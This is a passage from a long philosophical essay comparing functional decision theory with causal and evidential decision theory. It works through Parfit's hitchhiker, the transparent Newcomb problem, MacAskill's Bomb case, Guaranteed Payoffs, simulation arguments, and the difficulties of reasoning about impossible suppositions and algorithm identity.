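Adding $1,001,000 to each outcome of the hitchhiker problem produces the payoffs of the transparent boxes. Adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change which option is best.

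| Parfit's hitchhiker | Payoff | Payoff plus $1,001,000 | Transparent Newcomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the city and pays | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | Box B full, one-boxes |
| Reaches the city and keeps the money | $0 | $1,001,000 | Box B full, two-boxes |
| Stays in the desert | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 | Box B empty, two-boxes |

The expected losses of $10,990 for an agent who pays and $990,000 for one who doesn't correspond to expected winnings of $990,010 and $11,000, as in the FDT calculation. The break-even accuracy is therefore also the same, so an agent who follows FDT would pay even if the driver could judge people only slightly better than chance. The hitchhiker problem lacks only a choice for the agent left in the desert. This doesn't affect the result, because an agent who sees an empty box has an obvious best choice.

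The two predictions differ slightly, however. The driver detects lies, so she judges whether the agent sincerely expects to pay, while the predictor forecasts what the agent will actually do. A hitchhiker who sincerely promised to pay but changed her mind in the city would pass the driver's test and keep the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude this case by assuming that followers of CDT and EDT are smart enough to know what they would do on arrival, and so cannot honestly promise to pay. The problems are equivalent only for agents who can predict their own choices in this way.

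People may find it easier to influence their own intentions than to follow a policy. In *Pragmatic FDT and Predictors as Game Theory*, Armstrong suggests that a hitchhiker who cannot simply make herself appear trustworthy might become genuinely willing to pay by focusing on her gratitude to the driver. No one has a similar reason to be grateful to the predictor, which is one way a person could treat the two cases differently without being confused.

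Gratitude and promises also matter because they can give the agent a reason to pay that the table leaves out. If she cares about keeping her word to someone who saved her life, she can consistently pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the hitchhiker problem has moral overtones, and suggest that these and the vivid image of dying in the desert may distort people's intuitions. But a moral reason to pay is not necessarily a distortion.

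Given the equivalence, anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay purely for the sake of her own payoff has no good reason to take both boxes. A follower of CDT or EDT can consistently take both, because they would also keep the money once in the city. They can reply that paying the driver only seemed rational because the story made the payment look like part of the rescue.

### What would happen if she chose differently?

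Schwarz objects to how Yudkowsky and Soares describe the agent's alternatives. If the right-hand box, which corresponds to box B, is empty, then in the ordinary English sense you would get an empty box if you took it alone. According to Schwarz, they seem to hold instead that you would find $1,000,000 in it. He argues that nothing you do now can affect the contents, and that the predictor may have made a mistake. He adds that the long-run winnings of people who one-box have no bearing on whether a claim about what you would find is true.

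Schwarz says that using an empty box in his example loses no generality. Under Drescher's rule it does, because a follower of FDT who sees an empty box takes both boxes, as Schwarz thinks she should. The example does fit Schwarz's own, looser version of the problem. A commenter on *Coherent Care* makes the same correction to Demski's version, in which the updateless agent leaves the $1,000 beside an empty box.

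His objection still applies if the box is full. If the agent took both boxes, she would get $1,001,000. Yet when an FDT agent evaluates two-boxing, she gives 99% of the weight to cases where she sees an empty box and so never acts on her output for "full". Schwarz notices the same feature in blackmail cases, where FDT can evaluate an act by looking only at scenarios in which the agent doesn't perform it. He finds this hard to reconcile with the authors' talk of what would happen if she acted differently, since it is trivially true that if she did something, she would do it.

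Schwarz concedes that when the predictor is very reliable, we can also use what philosophers call a backtracking reading, where we consider what would have to have been different earlier for the agent to act differently now. On this reading, if she were to two-box, the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left the box empty. Schwarz credits Terry Horgan with this point, but thinks that the ordinary reading is still available, and that it is much more natural than the backtracking one when the predictor is less reliable.

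Yudkowsky and Soares describe the scenarios the agent imagines as tools for making a decision, like notes on scratch paper, and not as beliefs about the world. They therefore do not need to claim that she would find box B empty if she reached for both boxes. She can be certain that the box is full and still assign two-boxing a value of $11,000. Schwarz similarly recommends dropping the claims about what would happen if she acted differently and saying only that she should suppose that FDT had a different output. The two sides can then agree that taking both boxes would get her $1,001,000, but they would still disagree about whether that figure or the $11,000 should guide her choice.

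## Working out the answer for Bomb

In MacAskill's story, the predictor runs a simulation of the agent and puts a bomb in Left if the simulated agent takes Right. MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees when she looks into Left. FDT's recommendation depends on this, just as its recommendation for the transparent boxes depended on which case the predictor considered.

### What the simulated agent sees

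The predictor could show the simulated agent a bomb in Left, an empty Left box, or whatever the real agent will find there. The table gives the real agent's result under each arrangement, assuming the predictor makes no mistakes.

| Policy | Simulated agent sees a bomb | Simulated agent sees no bomb | Simulated agent sees the actual contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left whatever she sees | No bomb, pays nothing | No bomb, pays nothing | No bomb, pays nothing |
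| Right whatever she sees | Bomb, pays $100 | Bomb, pays $100 | Bomb, pays $100 |
| Right if there is a bomb, Left if not | Bomb, pays $100 | No bomb, pays nothing | Either of these; both forecasts are correct |
| Left if there is a bomb, Right if not | No bomb, pays $100 | Bomb, burns to death | No correct forecast |

Suppose the predictor simulates the agent seeing no bomb. In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Wei Dai points out that UDT then gives the ordinary answer, which is to take Right if there is a bomb, and he presumes that FDT does too. The agent would take Left if it were empty, and the predictor knows this, so it leaves the bomb out. If she sees a bomb anyway, the predictor has made one of its rare mistakes. Her response to the bomb didn't affect the prediction, so she takes Right and pays $100. Her prior expected cost is only $100 × 10⁻²⁴. CDT and EDT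 recommend the same choices.

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* says, in its author's comments, that the agent should take Left even in this version, because the predictor still ran her decision procedure. This overlooks the procedure's inputs. "I see a bomb" and "I see an empty box" are different inputs to her decision function, so it can give different outputs, just as two identical calculators can show different numbers if people press different keys.

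If the simulated agent sees the actual contents of Left, the prediction affects the choice being predicted, so the fixed-point test from the transparent Newcomb problem applies. An agent who takes Right if there is a bomb and Left if there isn't will make either prediction come true. The predictor therefore can't be wrong about her, but it can choose whether she pays $100. If it places a bomb with probability r, her policy costs her $100r on average.

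Always taking Left costs her nothing unless the predictor errs. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* compares the two policies by treating death as equivalent to losing $1,000,000. With an error rate of 10⁻²⁴, always taking Left costs $10⁻¹⁸ on average, so it is the better policy if r is above 10⁻²⁰. FDT therefore recommends taking Left if the predictor has even a slight tendency to place bombs when it doesn't need to, and taking Right if it practically never does. Soares makes a similar point in the same comments, saying that only a "trigger-happy" predictor could force him to take Left.

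An agent with the contrary policy takes Left if there is a bomb and Right if there isn't, so no prediction about her can be correct. Soares notes that the problem doesn't specify what the predictor does with her. Her policy would be the best one if the predictor rewarded her with a trillion-dollar coin, but useless if it put her in a room full of hornets.

FDT clearly gives the verdict that MacAskill attributes to it only in the version where the simulated agent sees a bomb. In that version, the predictor makes a conditional prediction, like the one in Drescher's rule, so how the agent would respond to a bomb determines whether she is likely to face one. Bomb*, the tighter version of the case, stipulates this setup.

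### What the note can tell her

The note is another reason to read the prediction as conditional. Armstrong argues that a straight predictor, whose forecast has no effect on anything the agent sees before choosing, couldn't leave a note that gives her information about the bomb. It would have to write the note before running the simulation, but whether it places a bomb depends on the result. For the note to be informative, the predictor has to consider what she would do if she read it. It then leaves both the note and the bomb if she would take Right, and neither if she would take Left.

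A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) raises a related objection. The agent might find no note, a note predicting Left, or a note predicting Right, so she has eight possible policies instead of two. One is to take Left if there is no note and otherwise do the opposite of what the note predicts. Let n be the probability that the predictor leaves a note and t the probability that a note is honest. The predictor is wrong about this agent whenever it leaves an honest note, so its error rate is at least n × t. An error rate of 10⁻²⁴ is possible only if notes are extremely rare or almost always false.

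If notes are that rare, the overall error rate gives little assurance that a given note is correct. The predictor could be wrong every time it leaves a note and still be wrong only once in a trillion trillion games. The commenter concludes that FDT recommends taking Right in almost all such versions.

This objection is sound against a predictor that honestly announces what the agent will do. It doesn't apply to a conditional prediction, which a contrary agent can't falsify, just as she couldn't under Drescher's rule. Another commenter on the same post argues that what the agent should do depends on which kind of prediction the note reports. If the note reports that she would take Right whatever note she saw, an agent who wouldn't do so can tell that the predictor has malfunctioned, and she should take Right. If it reports that she would take Right on being told about the bomb, she should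 take Left, because taking Left is how she influences the prediction.

The error rate is ambiguous. A commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* suggests that it could be a measured frequency, an average over some assumed population of agents, or an upper limit that holds for every possible agent. The upper limit is impossible if the predictor forecasts actual choices, because some possible agents would do the opposite of whatever it predicted.

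A measured error rate may also be weak evidence of the predictor's skill. A different commenter imagines "ObeyBot", which always does what the predictor forecast, so even a random number generator would predict it correctly every time. A sensible person behaves the same way in Bomb, taking Left if it is empty and Right if it contains a bomb. If most earlier players did this, the predictor could have achieved its record by guessing. An agent who always takes Left can rely on the stated error rate only if it holds for agents like her.

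### The calculation when the simulated agent sees a bomb

Suppose the prediction is conditional and the error rate applies to her. Let e be the error rate, and let D be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death. If she finds no bomb, she takes Left for free, so she only has to decide what to do if she finds one.

| Output on seeing a bomb | Predictor right (probability 1 − e) | Predictor wrong (probability e) | Expected cost |
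|---|---|---|---|
| Left | No bomb, pays nothing | Bomb, loses D | eD |
| Right | Bomb, pays $100 | No bomb, pays nothing | $100(1 − e) |

Left is the better output if eD is less than $100(1 − e), or

D < $100(1 − e)/e

At MacAskill's error rate, D must therefore be below about $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. If the predictor errs once in a million games, the limit is about $100 million. At an error rate of 1%, it is $9,900, so almost anyone who follows FDT would take Right.

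FDT therefore recommends Left only if the expected loss from burning is below $100. That requires a tiny error rate, so an agent who accepts the shocking recommendation to take Left despite the bomb will almost certainly never have to carry it out.

People may dislike the bargain even before they know there is a bomb. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a button that pays $100 and has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning you to death. The commenter expects most people to refuse to press it, and blames a bias about small probabilities of terrible outcomes. Armstrong also dislikes thought experiments in which one payoff dwarfs the other, because such large stakes tempt people to play safe. But someone could press the button and still refuse to take Left, because they would already know that Left will kill them, and they wouldn't know that about the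 button.

An agent could also reject the bargain by treating burning to death as infinitely bad. No error rate above zero would then be low enough to justify taking Left, and *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* agrees that FDT would recommend Right. However, almost everything a person does carries some risk of death, so the agent would have to assign almost every option an expected utility of negative infinity and could no longer compare them.

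### A small doubt about the story

These calculations assume that the agent is certain how the bomb got there. Suppose instead that, before looking, she thinks there is a one in a million chance that the predictor is a fraud and someone tossed a coin to decide whether to plant the bomb. If a coin toss did decide it, the chance of a bomb is 50% whatever her policy is.

If she would take Left on seeing a bomb, her expected cost is now about

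0.000001 × 0.5 × D = 0.0000005D

The predictor's own errors add so little that we can ignore them. If she would take Right, she still expects to pay almost exactly $100. Left is now better only if D is below about $200 million, compared with $10²⁶ without the doubt.

A doubt of one in a thousand would reduce the limit to about $200,000. By contrast, it hardly matters if she is unsure what the simulated agent saw. If she thought it equally likely that it saw a bomb or an empty box, the limit would only fall by half, to $5 × 10²⁵.

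A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* says that in Bomb even a tiny amount of uncertainty about the set-up makes Left too dangerous. This depends on how bad death is for the agent. If it is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a one in a million doubt adds 50 cents to the expected cost of taking Left, and FDT still recommends it. The doubt would have to exceed about 1 in 5,000 to change the answer. But most people would presumably need far more than $200 million to accept being burned to death, so even with a one in a million doubt they should take Right.

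Even where the doubt doesn't change FDT's verdict, it makes the verdict stranger. Suppose an agent who would take Left sees a bomb. The coin toss is about 500 quadrillion times likelier to be the reason it is there than a mistake by the predictor, so she can be almost certain that the bomb has nothing to do with her decision procedure. Yet if D is below $200 million, FDT still recommends Left, because it uses the probabilities she had before she looked.

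### Guaranteed Payoffs

Under MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain of each option's outcome should choose the option with the best one, which rules out taking Left in Bomb. He argues that any plausible theory should agree with this principle because nobody needs expected utility theory to work out what to do under certainty.

MacAskill gives two answers to the objection that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of a fact about the world. The first is that an agent assigns probability 1 to anything that is part of her evidence. The second is that one could restate the principle for agents who are merely close to certain, which would make little difference to Bomb.

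Followers of EDT also take Right in Bomb, so one commenter on his critique isn't quite right to complain that the principle merely judges FDT by the standard of CDT. But several commenters point out that the principle also requires Parfit's hitchhiker to keep her $1,000 once she has reached the city. Anyone who thinks she should pay purely for the sake of her own payoff must reject or restrict the principle.

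In his comments on the critique, Demski accepts a version of the principle for agents who had no relevant uncertainty even in their prior. Bomb doesn't meet that condition, because its predictor either might be wrong, which brings in prior uncertainty, or is never wrong, which makes it impossible to take Left after seeing a bomb there. If the problem consisted only of a box that kills you and a box that costs $100, FDT would recommend Right. CDT and EDT treat that simple choice and Bomb as the same problem, whereas FDT treats them as very different.

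MacAskill objects to judging choices by the prior at all. Suppose someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and discovers that she prefers hummus. He says that the prior favours avocado, although she should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that the prior is for evaluating policies, and that the policy "eat whichever I turn out to prefer" has a higher prior expected utility than "eat avocado whatever happens". As long as nobody predicts what she will order, the best policy is to act on what she has learned. The sandwich example is therefore not a counterexample to using the prior, but it also does not support using it in Bomb, where following the best policy means choosing an act that is worse given what the agent has learned.

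### Gamblers, coin bets and loans

Demski compares the unlucky agent in Bomb to a gambler who accepts a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational. Another commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, compares MacAskill's objection to mocking people for boarding a plane that later crashed. We should judge the passengers by what they knew when they boarded.

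Soares makes the point with three games. A die selects which one is played, and the player does not see the result. The low, middle and high moves pay $5, $4 and $0 in the first game, $0, $4 and $5 in the second, and $5, $4 and $5 in the third. The middle move is not the best in any game, but it has the highest expected payoff, at $4 compared with about $3.33 for each of the others.

All three comparisons leave out an important feature of Bomb, which is that the agent has seen the bomb and can still take Right. The gambler can't take back her bet, the passengers can't leave the plane in mid-air, and Soares's player doesn't know which game she is in. One critic in the comments on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* says that taking Left would be perfectly reasonable if the boxes stayed closed until the agent had chosen. It would then be a gamble with excellent odds.

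A defender of FDT can reply that an agent who would back out on seeing a bomb could never have had the good odds, because the predictor would have foreseen this and she would have lost $100. That is true, and it explains why she would want to be unable to back out. But the critic is asking why she shouldn't back out when she can.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* also includes a case in which Guaranteed Payoffs blocks a profitable arrangement. A good predictor offers the agent a bet on a fair coin. She wins $2 if she calls it correctly and owes $1 if she doesn't. Nobody enforces the debt, but the predictor pays her winnings only if it predicts that she would have paid had she lost. She calls heads and the coin lands tails. She is now certain that paying would cost her $1 and that refusing would cost her nothing, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to refuse.

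If the predictor is always right, an agent who would refuse never collects any winnings, while one who would pay makes an average of

0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50

per bet. If the predictor is wrong with probability e, paying is worth $0.50 − $e and refusing is worth $e, so paying is the better policy as long as e is below 25%.

This case tests the principle better than Bomb does in one respect, because the stakes are small and fear of fire doesn't affect the answer. It shows that following Guaranteed Payoffs can cost an agent money. A defender of the principle can answer, as with the transparent boxes, that the agent should bind herself in advance if she can but otherwise has no reason to pay.

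A commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* tests that answer with two loans. In both, a borrower badly needs $1,000, and the lender, Bob, wants $1,100 back in a year but can't rely on the courts. In the first, she agrees to an implant that will kill her if she doesn't repay him. In the second, Bob's psychologists can tell what she would do in any future situation, and he will lend to her only if she would repay him even in the very unlikely event that she needed the $1,100 to save her life.

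The commenter argues that if accepting the device can be worthwhile, so can having the character Bob is looking for. If the unlikely event occurs, the borrower dies either way, because the device would kill her if she spent the money to save herself. The critic who rejected Left denies that having such a character is to her advantage, and insists that "pay up or die" differs from "pay up and die".

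The two arrangements do have the same benefits and drawbacks when she takes out the loan. But the device leaves her no way to survive, whereas a borrower with the right character could survive and chooses not to. Someone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs thinks this difference determines what she ought to do when the day comes, but someone who follows FDT disagrees, provided that Bob's psychologists are accurate enough.

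### Might she be the simulation?

Another reply, given in *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, is that the agent doesn't know she will burn, because the simulated agent sees the same things as the real one and neither can tell which she is. If she is the simulated one, taking Left kills no one and leads the predictor to leave the bomb out, which saves the real agent $100.

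The post compares this with a person waking up in one of two identical rooms after a coin toss. A box in the room contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails, so taking the box is worth $4,950 on average. Advising her to leave the box if the coin landed tails would be pointless, because she can't tell how it landed. The post argues that MacAskill makes the same mistake when he writes that the agent takes Left in full knowledge of what will happen.

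Even if she can't tell which agent she is, that doesn't settle what she should do. Suppose she follows CDT and cares about the real agent as much as about herself. If she expects to take Right, she should think that the simulated agent and the real one both see a bomb, so she is about equally likely to be either. Taking Left would save $100 if she is simulated, but would cost her D instead of $100 if she is real. She should therefore take Right if D is more than $200.

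Now suppose she expects to take Left. The simulated agent sees a bomb in every game, but the real one sees it only once in a trillion trillion games, so she is almost certainly the simulated one, and taking Left is the better choice. CDT thus supports whichever choice she expected to make. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* says that an agent who sees the bomb is almost certainly a simulation, but this is true only of an agent who would take Left.

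FDT avoids this difficulty because one output determines both choices, and it doesn't need a simulation. In the comments on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, one reader supposes that the predictor works out the agent's choice by carefully analysing her brain. FDT still recommends Left, but there is no simulated agent that she could be, so the reply can't explain away the verdict in general.

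Bentham's Bulldog also stipulates that the simulation isn't conscious. Since he is conscious, he knows he isn't the simulation. A commenter on MacAskill's critique anticipates this answer and suggests that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person might have to be conscious too.

Whether or not that is so, the stipulation counts against the claim that the agent might be the simulation, but not against FDT. A faithful simulation of someone who reasons "I am conscious, so I am real" would reason the same way and reach the same conclusion. The agent's confidence that she is real would therefore not make her output differ from the simulation's.

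His other answer is that decision theory usually assumes self-interested agents. If he were the simulated agent, he would care about what happened to himself, and the real agent's $100 would give him no reason to take Left.

Wei Dai developed this thought in 2019 and concluded that a version of the Bomb argument works, at least for humans. He imagines an agent who cares only about herself, whether she is the simulated agent or the real one. She reasons that if she is simulated, the simulation will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will burn her, so she should take Right.

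UDT can't represent her values because its utility function ranks complete histories of the world, and she needs one that ranks histories with a marker showing which person is her. Without the marker, she would in effect have to care about her copies, because nothing in the ranking distinguishes them from her. Dai thinks this is a problem if the theory is meant for people, who plausibly do have such selfish values, but not if it is meant for an AI, since he sees no point in building an AI with those values.

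Another commenter replied that even a selfish person, before opening her eyes, would want to commit to taking Left. On this view, taking Right shows only that she failed to make a beneficial commitment. Dai agreed that she would want to commit, but said she could reply that she hadn't, and that given her values it was now rational to take Right. The commenter accepted this.

An agent who cares only about herself, and not about any copy of her, thus has a reason to take Right that depends on the possibility of being simulated but not on Guaranteed Payoffs. If the predictor only analyses brains, there is just one agent, and her selfish and unselfish values support the same policy.

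### Ransomware and a severed leg

Armstrong defends the verdict by changing the story. In the new version, an extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. The company can pay, which corresponds to taking Right, or refuse and lose the data, which corresponds to taking Left with the bomb inside. A refusal also leaves the extortionist worse off, for example through wasted effort and police attention. The extortionist therefore predicts what the company would do and attacks only if it expects payment. Armstrong adds only this harm to the predictor, which gives it a reason to leave the bomb out for people who would take Left.

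A company that never pays will rarely face an attack. If the extortionist misjudges the company and attacks anyway, it loses its data, but few people would call its policy irrational because of that loss. The arithmetic is the same as in Bomb. If the extortionist wrongly attacks 1% of the companies that would refuse and wrongly spares 1% of those that would pay, FDT recommends refusing only if the data is worth less than $9,900.

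The comparison makes the policy look more familiar, but part of the policy's appeal comes from features that MacAskill removed from Bomb. A real company may expect further attacks, has a reputation to protect, and may not want to reward a criminal. If, as in Bomb, this were the only attack the company could ever face and nobody were left to hear how it responded, refusing to pay $100 for valuable data would be much harder to defend.

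Bentham's Bulldog gives a version of the story that removes a common defence of FDT. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates the agent to predict whether, thirty years after waking, she would painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. The predictor is right 99.9% of the time and wakes her only if it predicts that she would. Being awake is very good for her. She wakes up, and thirty years later, according to FDT, she should cut off her leg.

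This prediction is also conditional, since an agent whom the predictor leaves asleep never reaches the choice. Let W be the value to her of waking up and L the loss from cutting off her leg. An agent who would cut off her leg has an expected value of 0.999(W − L), and one who would not has an expected value of 0.001W. So FDT recommends cutting off the leg if L is less than about 99.9% of W.

In Bomb, an agent who follows FDT can say that she will almost certainly never have to burn. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* relies heavily on this point. In the leg case, however, the predictor wakes her because it has judged her correctly, so followers of FDT lose their legs 99.9% of the time. A defender therefore can't dismiss this loss as a rare result of a good policy.

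The defender has another reply that is unavailable in Bomb. The agent with one leg has had thirty years of life that she would otherwise almost certainly have missed, much as Parfit's hitchhiker has had a ride to the city. The critic who rejects Left in Bomb would pay the driver, partly because the hitchhiker has received something valuable, while the agent in Bomb gets nothing for burning. Someone who finds this difference important might accept FDT's verdict about the leg more readily than its verdict about the bomb, even though followers of FDT would lose a leg far more often than they would burn. Bentham's Bulldog rejects both verdicts for the same reason. When the agent picks up the knife, the probability that she is awake is already 100%, and cutting off her leg can't raise it.

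## When the theory gives no definite answer

The calculations for the transparent boxes and for Bomb assume that the prediction would have been different if the agent's decision function had produced a different output. This assumption is reasonable if the predictor's model of her computes the same function as she does.

FDT does not include a method for working out what else would change if the decision function's output were different. Yudkowsky and Soares first consider an operator that would adjust the agent's probabilities to a scenario in which any given mathematical statement was true, but they don't know how to define one. Their equation instead assumes that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on what. They say that working out how to build such a graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Anyone who applies FDT to a problem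 therefore has to draw the graph first, and the answer is only as definite as the reasons for drawing an arrow from the decision function to the prediction.

### What follows from a mathematical falsehood

Suppose an agent's function outputs "one-box". To evaluate two-boxing, she must suppose that it outputs "two-box", which is mathematically impossible. Schwarz compares this with proof by contradiction. To show that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one and draws out the consequences until she reaches a contradiction. But in ordinary logic, everything follows from a contradiction. If the agent reasoned this way, she would conclude that if her function output "two-box", box B would be empty and would also contain $1,000,000. Every act except the one her function actually outputs would have every consequence, so she could not compare her options. Agents who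 search for proofs face a version of this problem when they find spurious proofs.

She therefore needs to change one mathematical fact while keeping most of the others, which she can do in many ways. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists five readings of "6288 + 1048 is not 7336". If the rest of arithmetic stays the same, subtracting 7336 from both sides shows that 0 is not equal to 0. If addition has an exception only for this pair of numbers, (6288 + 1) + 1047 is still 7336 but 6288 + (1 + 1047) is not. Or perhaps the numeral "1048" stands for some other number. Likewise, if FDT recommended two-boxing, it might differ from the real theory only on this input, or it might compare options differently everywhere.

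This ambiguity affects the transparent Newcomb problem, where the FDT calculation changed the agent's output on seeing a full box but held fixed her output on seeing an empty one. Schwarz asks whether we may hold other outputs fixed. If we may not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares give each input its own variable. This avoids the difficulty, but they have no general theory that justifies it.

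*Contaminated Worlds Theory* speculates that the agent could use the contradictions. She would discard every option from which she could prove that 0 = 1, leaving only the one that FDT actually recommends. However, FDT is supposed to reach its recommendation by comparing options, and this method leaves nothing to compare. It also reverses Nesov's protection against spurious proofs, since the agent would discard any option that she proved she wouldn't take, however good it was.

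Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians can reason comfortably about what would follow if an unsettled conjecture were false, even though its falsehood may be impossible. The agent's task is also easier than reasoning about impossibilities in general, because she only needs to know how the prediction would change. This is a good reason to think some such reasoning is possible, but it doesn't settle which conclusions she should draw.

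### Whether the probabilities still make sense

Schwarz also worries that the probabilities in an FDT calculation may be incoherent. The agent is presumably certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, and these may imply that her function outputs "one-box". When she supposes that it outputs "two-box", she gives probability 1 both to the axioms and to something they rule out. This violates the ordinary rules of probability, which require her to be certain of whatever follows from a certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by James Joyce, which derives expected utility maximisation from simpler conditions on an agent's preferences and beliefs, applies to FDT as well as CDT. But Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes the agent's probabilities remain coherent when she supposes something.

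Demski replies that an agent using logical induction need not be certain of everything her axioms imply. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. He concedes that researchers have so far used it only to define a kind of conditional probability, which is closer to EDT than to FDT.

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), instead proposes that an agent may use "and" and "not" differently within an impossible supposition, while the theorist describing the agent uses them in their classical senses. The agent can then be certain of a sentence she would write as "A and not A" without the theorist ever assigning a positive probability to a real contradiction. This keeps the probabilities coherent, but someone still has to choose among many reinterpretations. Kocurek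 accepts that different reinterpretations are reasonable in different contexts, and that the problem remains partly unsolved.

### Supposing that one had a different algorithm

Kocurek also argues that most people don't need to suppose anything impossible. "My decision algorithm" can mean the particular function that the agent runs, which could not have had a different output. But it can also mean whichever function she happens to run, and she could have run a different one. Schwarz similarly asks why the agent shouldn't suppose instead that she is the kind of agent who two-boxes. According to Kocurek, the impossible supposition matters only to an agent who would remain certain which function she runs even while supposing that it had a different output. Such certainty is rare among people, but may be more common among artificial agents that can read their own source code.

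The contingent supposition works well if the predictor studied the agent, because if she had run a different function, the predictor would have studied that one and made a different prediction. The supposition works less well if she is playing a prisoner's dilemma against a duplicate on the other side of the universe. If she had run a different function, her duplicate would still have run the old one, so she would lose FDT's reason to cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar variant of FDT because the agent would have to imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function responds as if it were different, which brings back the original problem. Their objection holds for the distant duplicate, but not for a predictor who would have examined whatever function she ran.

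### Whether CDT has the same problem

In his comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski argued that CDT must also deal with impossible suppositions. He reasoned that physics is mathematics, so supposing that a physical event had gone differently means supposing that mathematics was different. A commenter replied that one can take a mathematical model of a physical system, change its state at some moment, and calculate what happens next. The change breaks a law of physics, but the calculation is well defined. Demski agreed and withdrew his argument.

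CDT has a related difficulty if the laws of nature are deterministic. If the agent had chosen differently, it seems that either a law would have been broken or the universe would have had different initial conditions. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* presents one attempt to avoid both conclusions as unconvincing. Still, neither conclusion is a contradiction. Bentham's Bulldog quotes Schwarz's point that when causal decision theorists consider one-boxing, they can consider a scenario in which the decision function also outputs "one-box".

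Demski is more convincing when he says that CDT also assumes a graph without explaining how to obtain it. But as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, Judea Pearl has explained how to infer causes from observation and experiment, and nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. Demski doubts that causes are so much easier to learn, since a robot that keeps playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself might more easily conclude that it controls the simulation than that the two are causally independent. The robot would see their moves match every time, but it could not tell from that alone whether they were computing the same function or merely shared some trait.

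### A predictor who goes by nationality

MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that a predictor doesn't need a model of the agent. It could use the agent's past behavior, or just their nationality if Scots tend to one-box and English people tend to two-box. It only has to do better than chance to create a Newcomb problem. Since such a predictor does nothing resembling the agent's reasoning, FDT seems to treat the match between prediction and choice as a mere correlation and recommend two-boxing. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT would two-box in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it.

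Defenders of FDT can accept this verdict, as Demski suggested to MacAskill. A Scot who knows that the predictor has filled the box because of her nationality gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. MacAskill replies that people who favoured one-boxing never seemed to care whether the predictor was running a simulation. Neal adds that if FDT two-boxes here, the complaint that followers of CDT end up poorer applies equally to followers of FDT.

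It is not even clear that FDT two-boxes. Demski suggests that if the agent's decision had been different, the decisions of people who resemble her might have been different too. Suppose the predictor fills the box for Scots if most Scots one-box, and only 45% do. Another 10%, including the agent, two-box because of a fairy tale they read as children. If her reasoning had led her to one-box, perhaps theirs would have too, in which case 55% would one-box and the predictor would fill the box. If the figure had started at 35%, the same change would have raised it only to 45%, and the box would have stayed empty. FDT's recommendation therefore depends on how many other people's decisions change with hers, and the theory has no rule for determining that number. Neal considers a similar idea, in which the agent imagines different choices by the earlier players whose behaviour the predictor studied,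 and calls it "a rather extravagant hypothetical".

One could try to fill this gap with ordinary probabilities, by asking what the agent would expect to find if she learned that her algorithm one-boxes. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this turns FDT into an updateless version of EDT. The agent would one-box even if the predictor only checked for a gene that correlates with two-boxing. He argues that counting only correlations with other algorithms doesn't help either. He imagines a program that checks whether people have a lesion and, if they do, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. Their smoking then correlates with the program's output, so the revised theory implies that they shouldn't smoke, which is a conclusion FDT was supposed to avoid.

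He also claims that FDT makes no recommendation unless the predictor runs an exact simulation. This is too strict, since calculators with different designs can compute the same sum, and a predictor could prove what a program will output without copying it. But approximate models are a problem. If the predictor runs a perfect copy of the agent but misreads the result 1% of the time, it is 99% accurate whichever output she supposes her function has. If it uses a simplified model that is right about 99% of people, she can't infer from that figure whether the model would still have matched her if her function had the other output.

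### Two calculators and a minus sign

MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't and omits it whenever ours does. If the sign means "negative" in that country, the calculator computes the negative of each answer, but if people there use it to mark positive numbers, the calculator computes the same answers as ours and displays them differently. MacAskill concludes that whether the two calculators run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret the symbols. Whether a simulation runs the agent's algorithm would then also depend on interpretation, and so would FDT's recommendation.

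The minus sign alone does not have this effect. FDT requires the prediction to vary with the agent's output, but the prediction and the output can use different notation. Suppose the predictor's computer prints "two" when the agent would one-box, and the predictor, knowing this, fills the box. The box is then full if the agent one-boxes, whatever we call the algorithm.

The larger worry is that if we allow translations between processes, too many things will count as running the same algorithm. Most accounts say that a physical system performs a computation if its states map onto the steps of that computation, and a system usually has many such mappings. If part of the US economy mapped onto the agent's algorithm, under FDT she would have to imagine the economy changing along with the prediction. MacAskill says the best reply would be an account of physical computation that avoids such results.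 Demski agrees that a good account must avoid them, and considers this requirement one of the main obstacles to finding one. But he thinks we need such an account anyway. For instance, if suffering depends on which computations are running, we need one to tell which organisms are suffering. People who share his view of the mind therefore have a reason to expect a solution, though his argument doesn't provide one.

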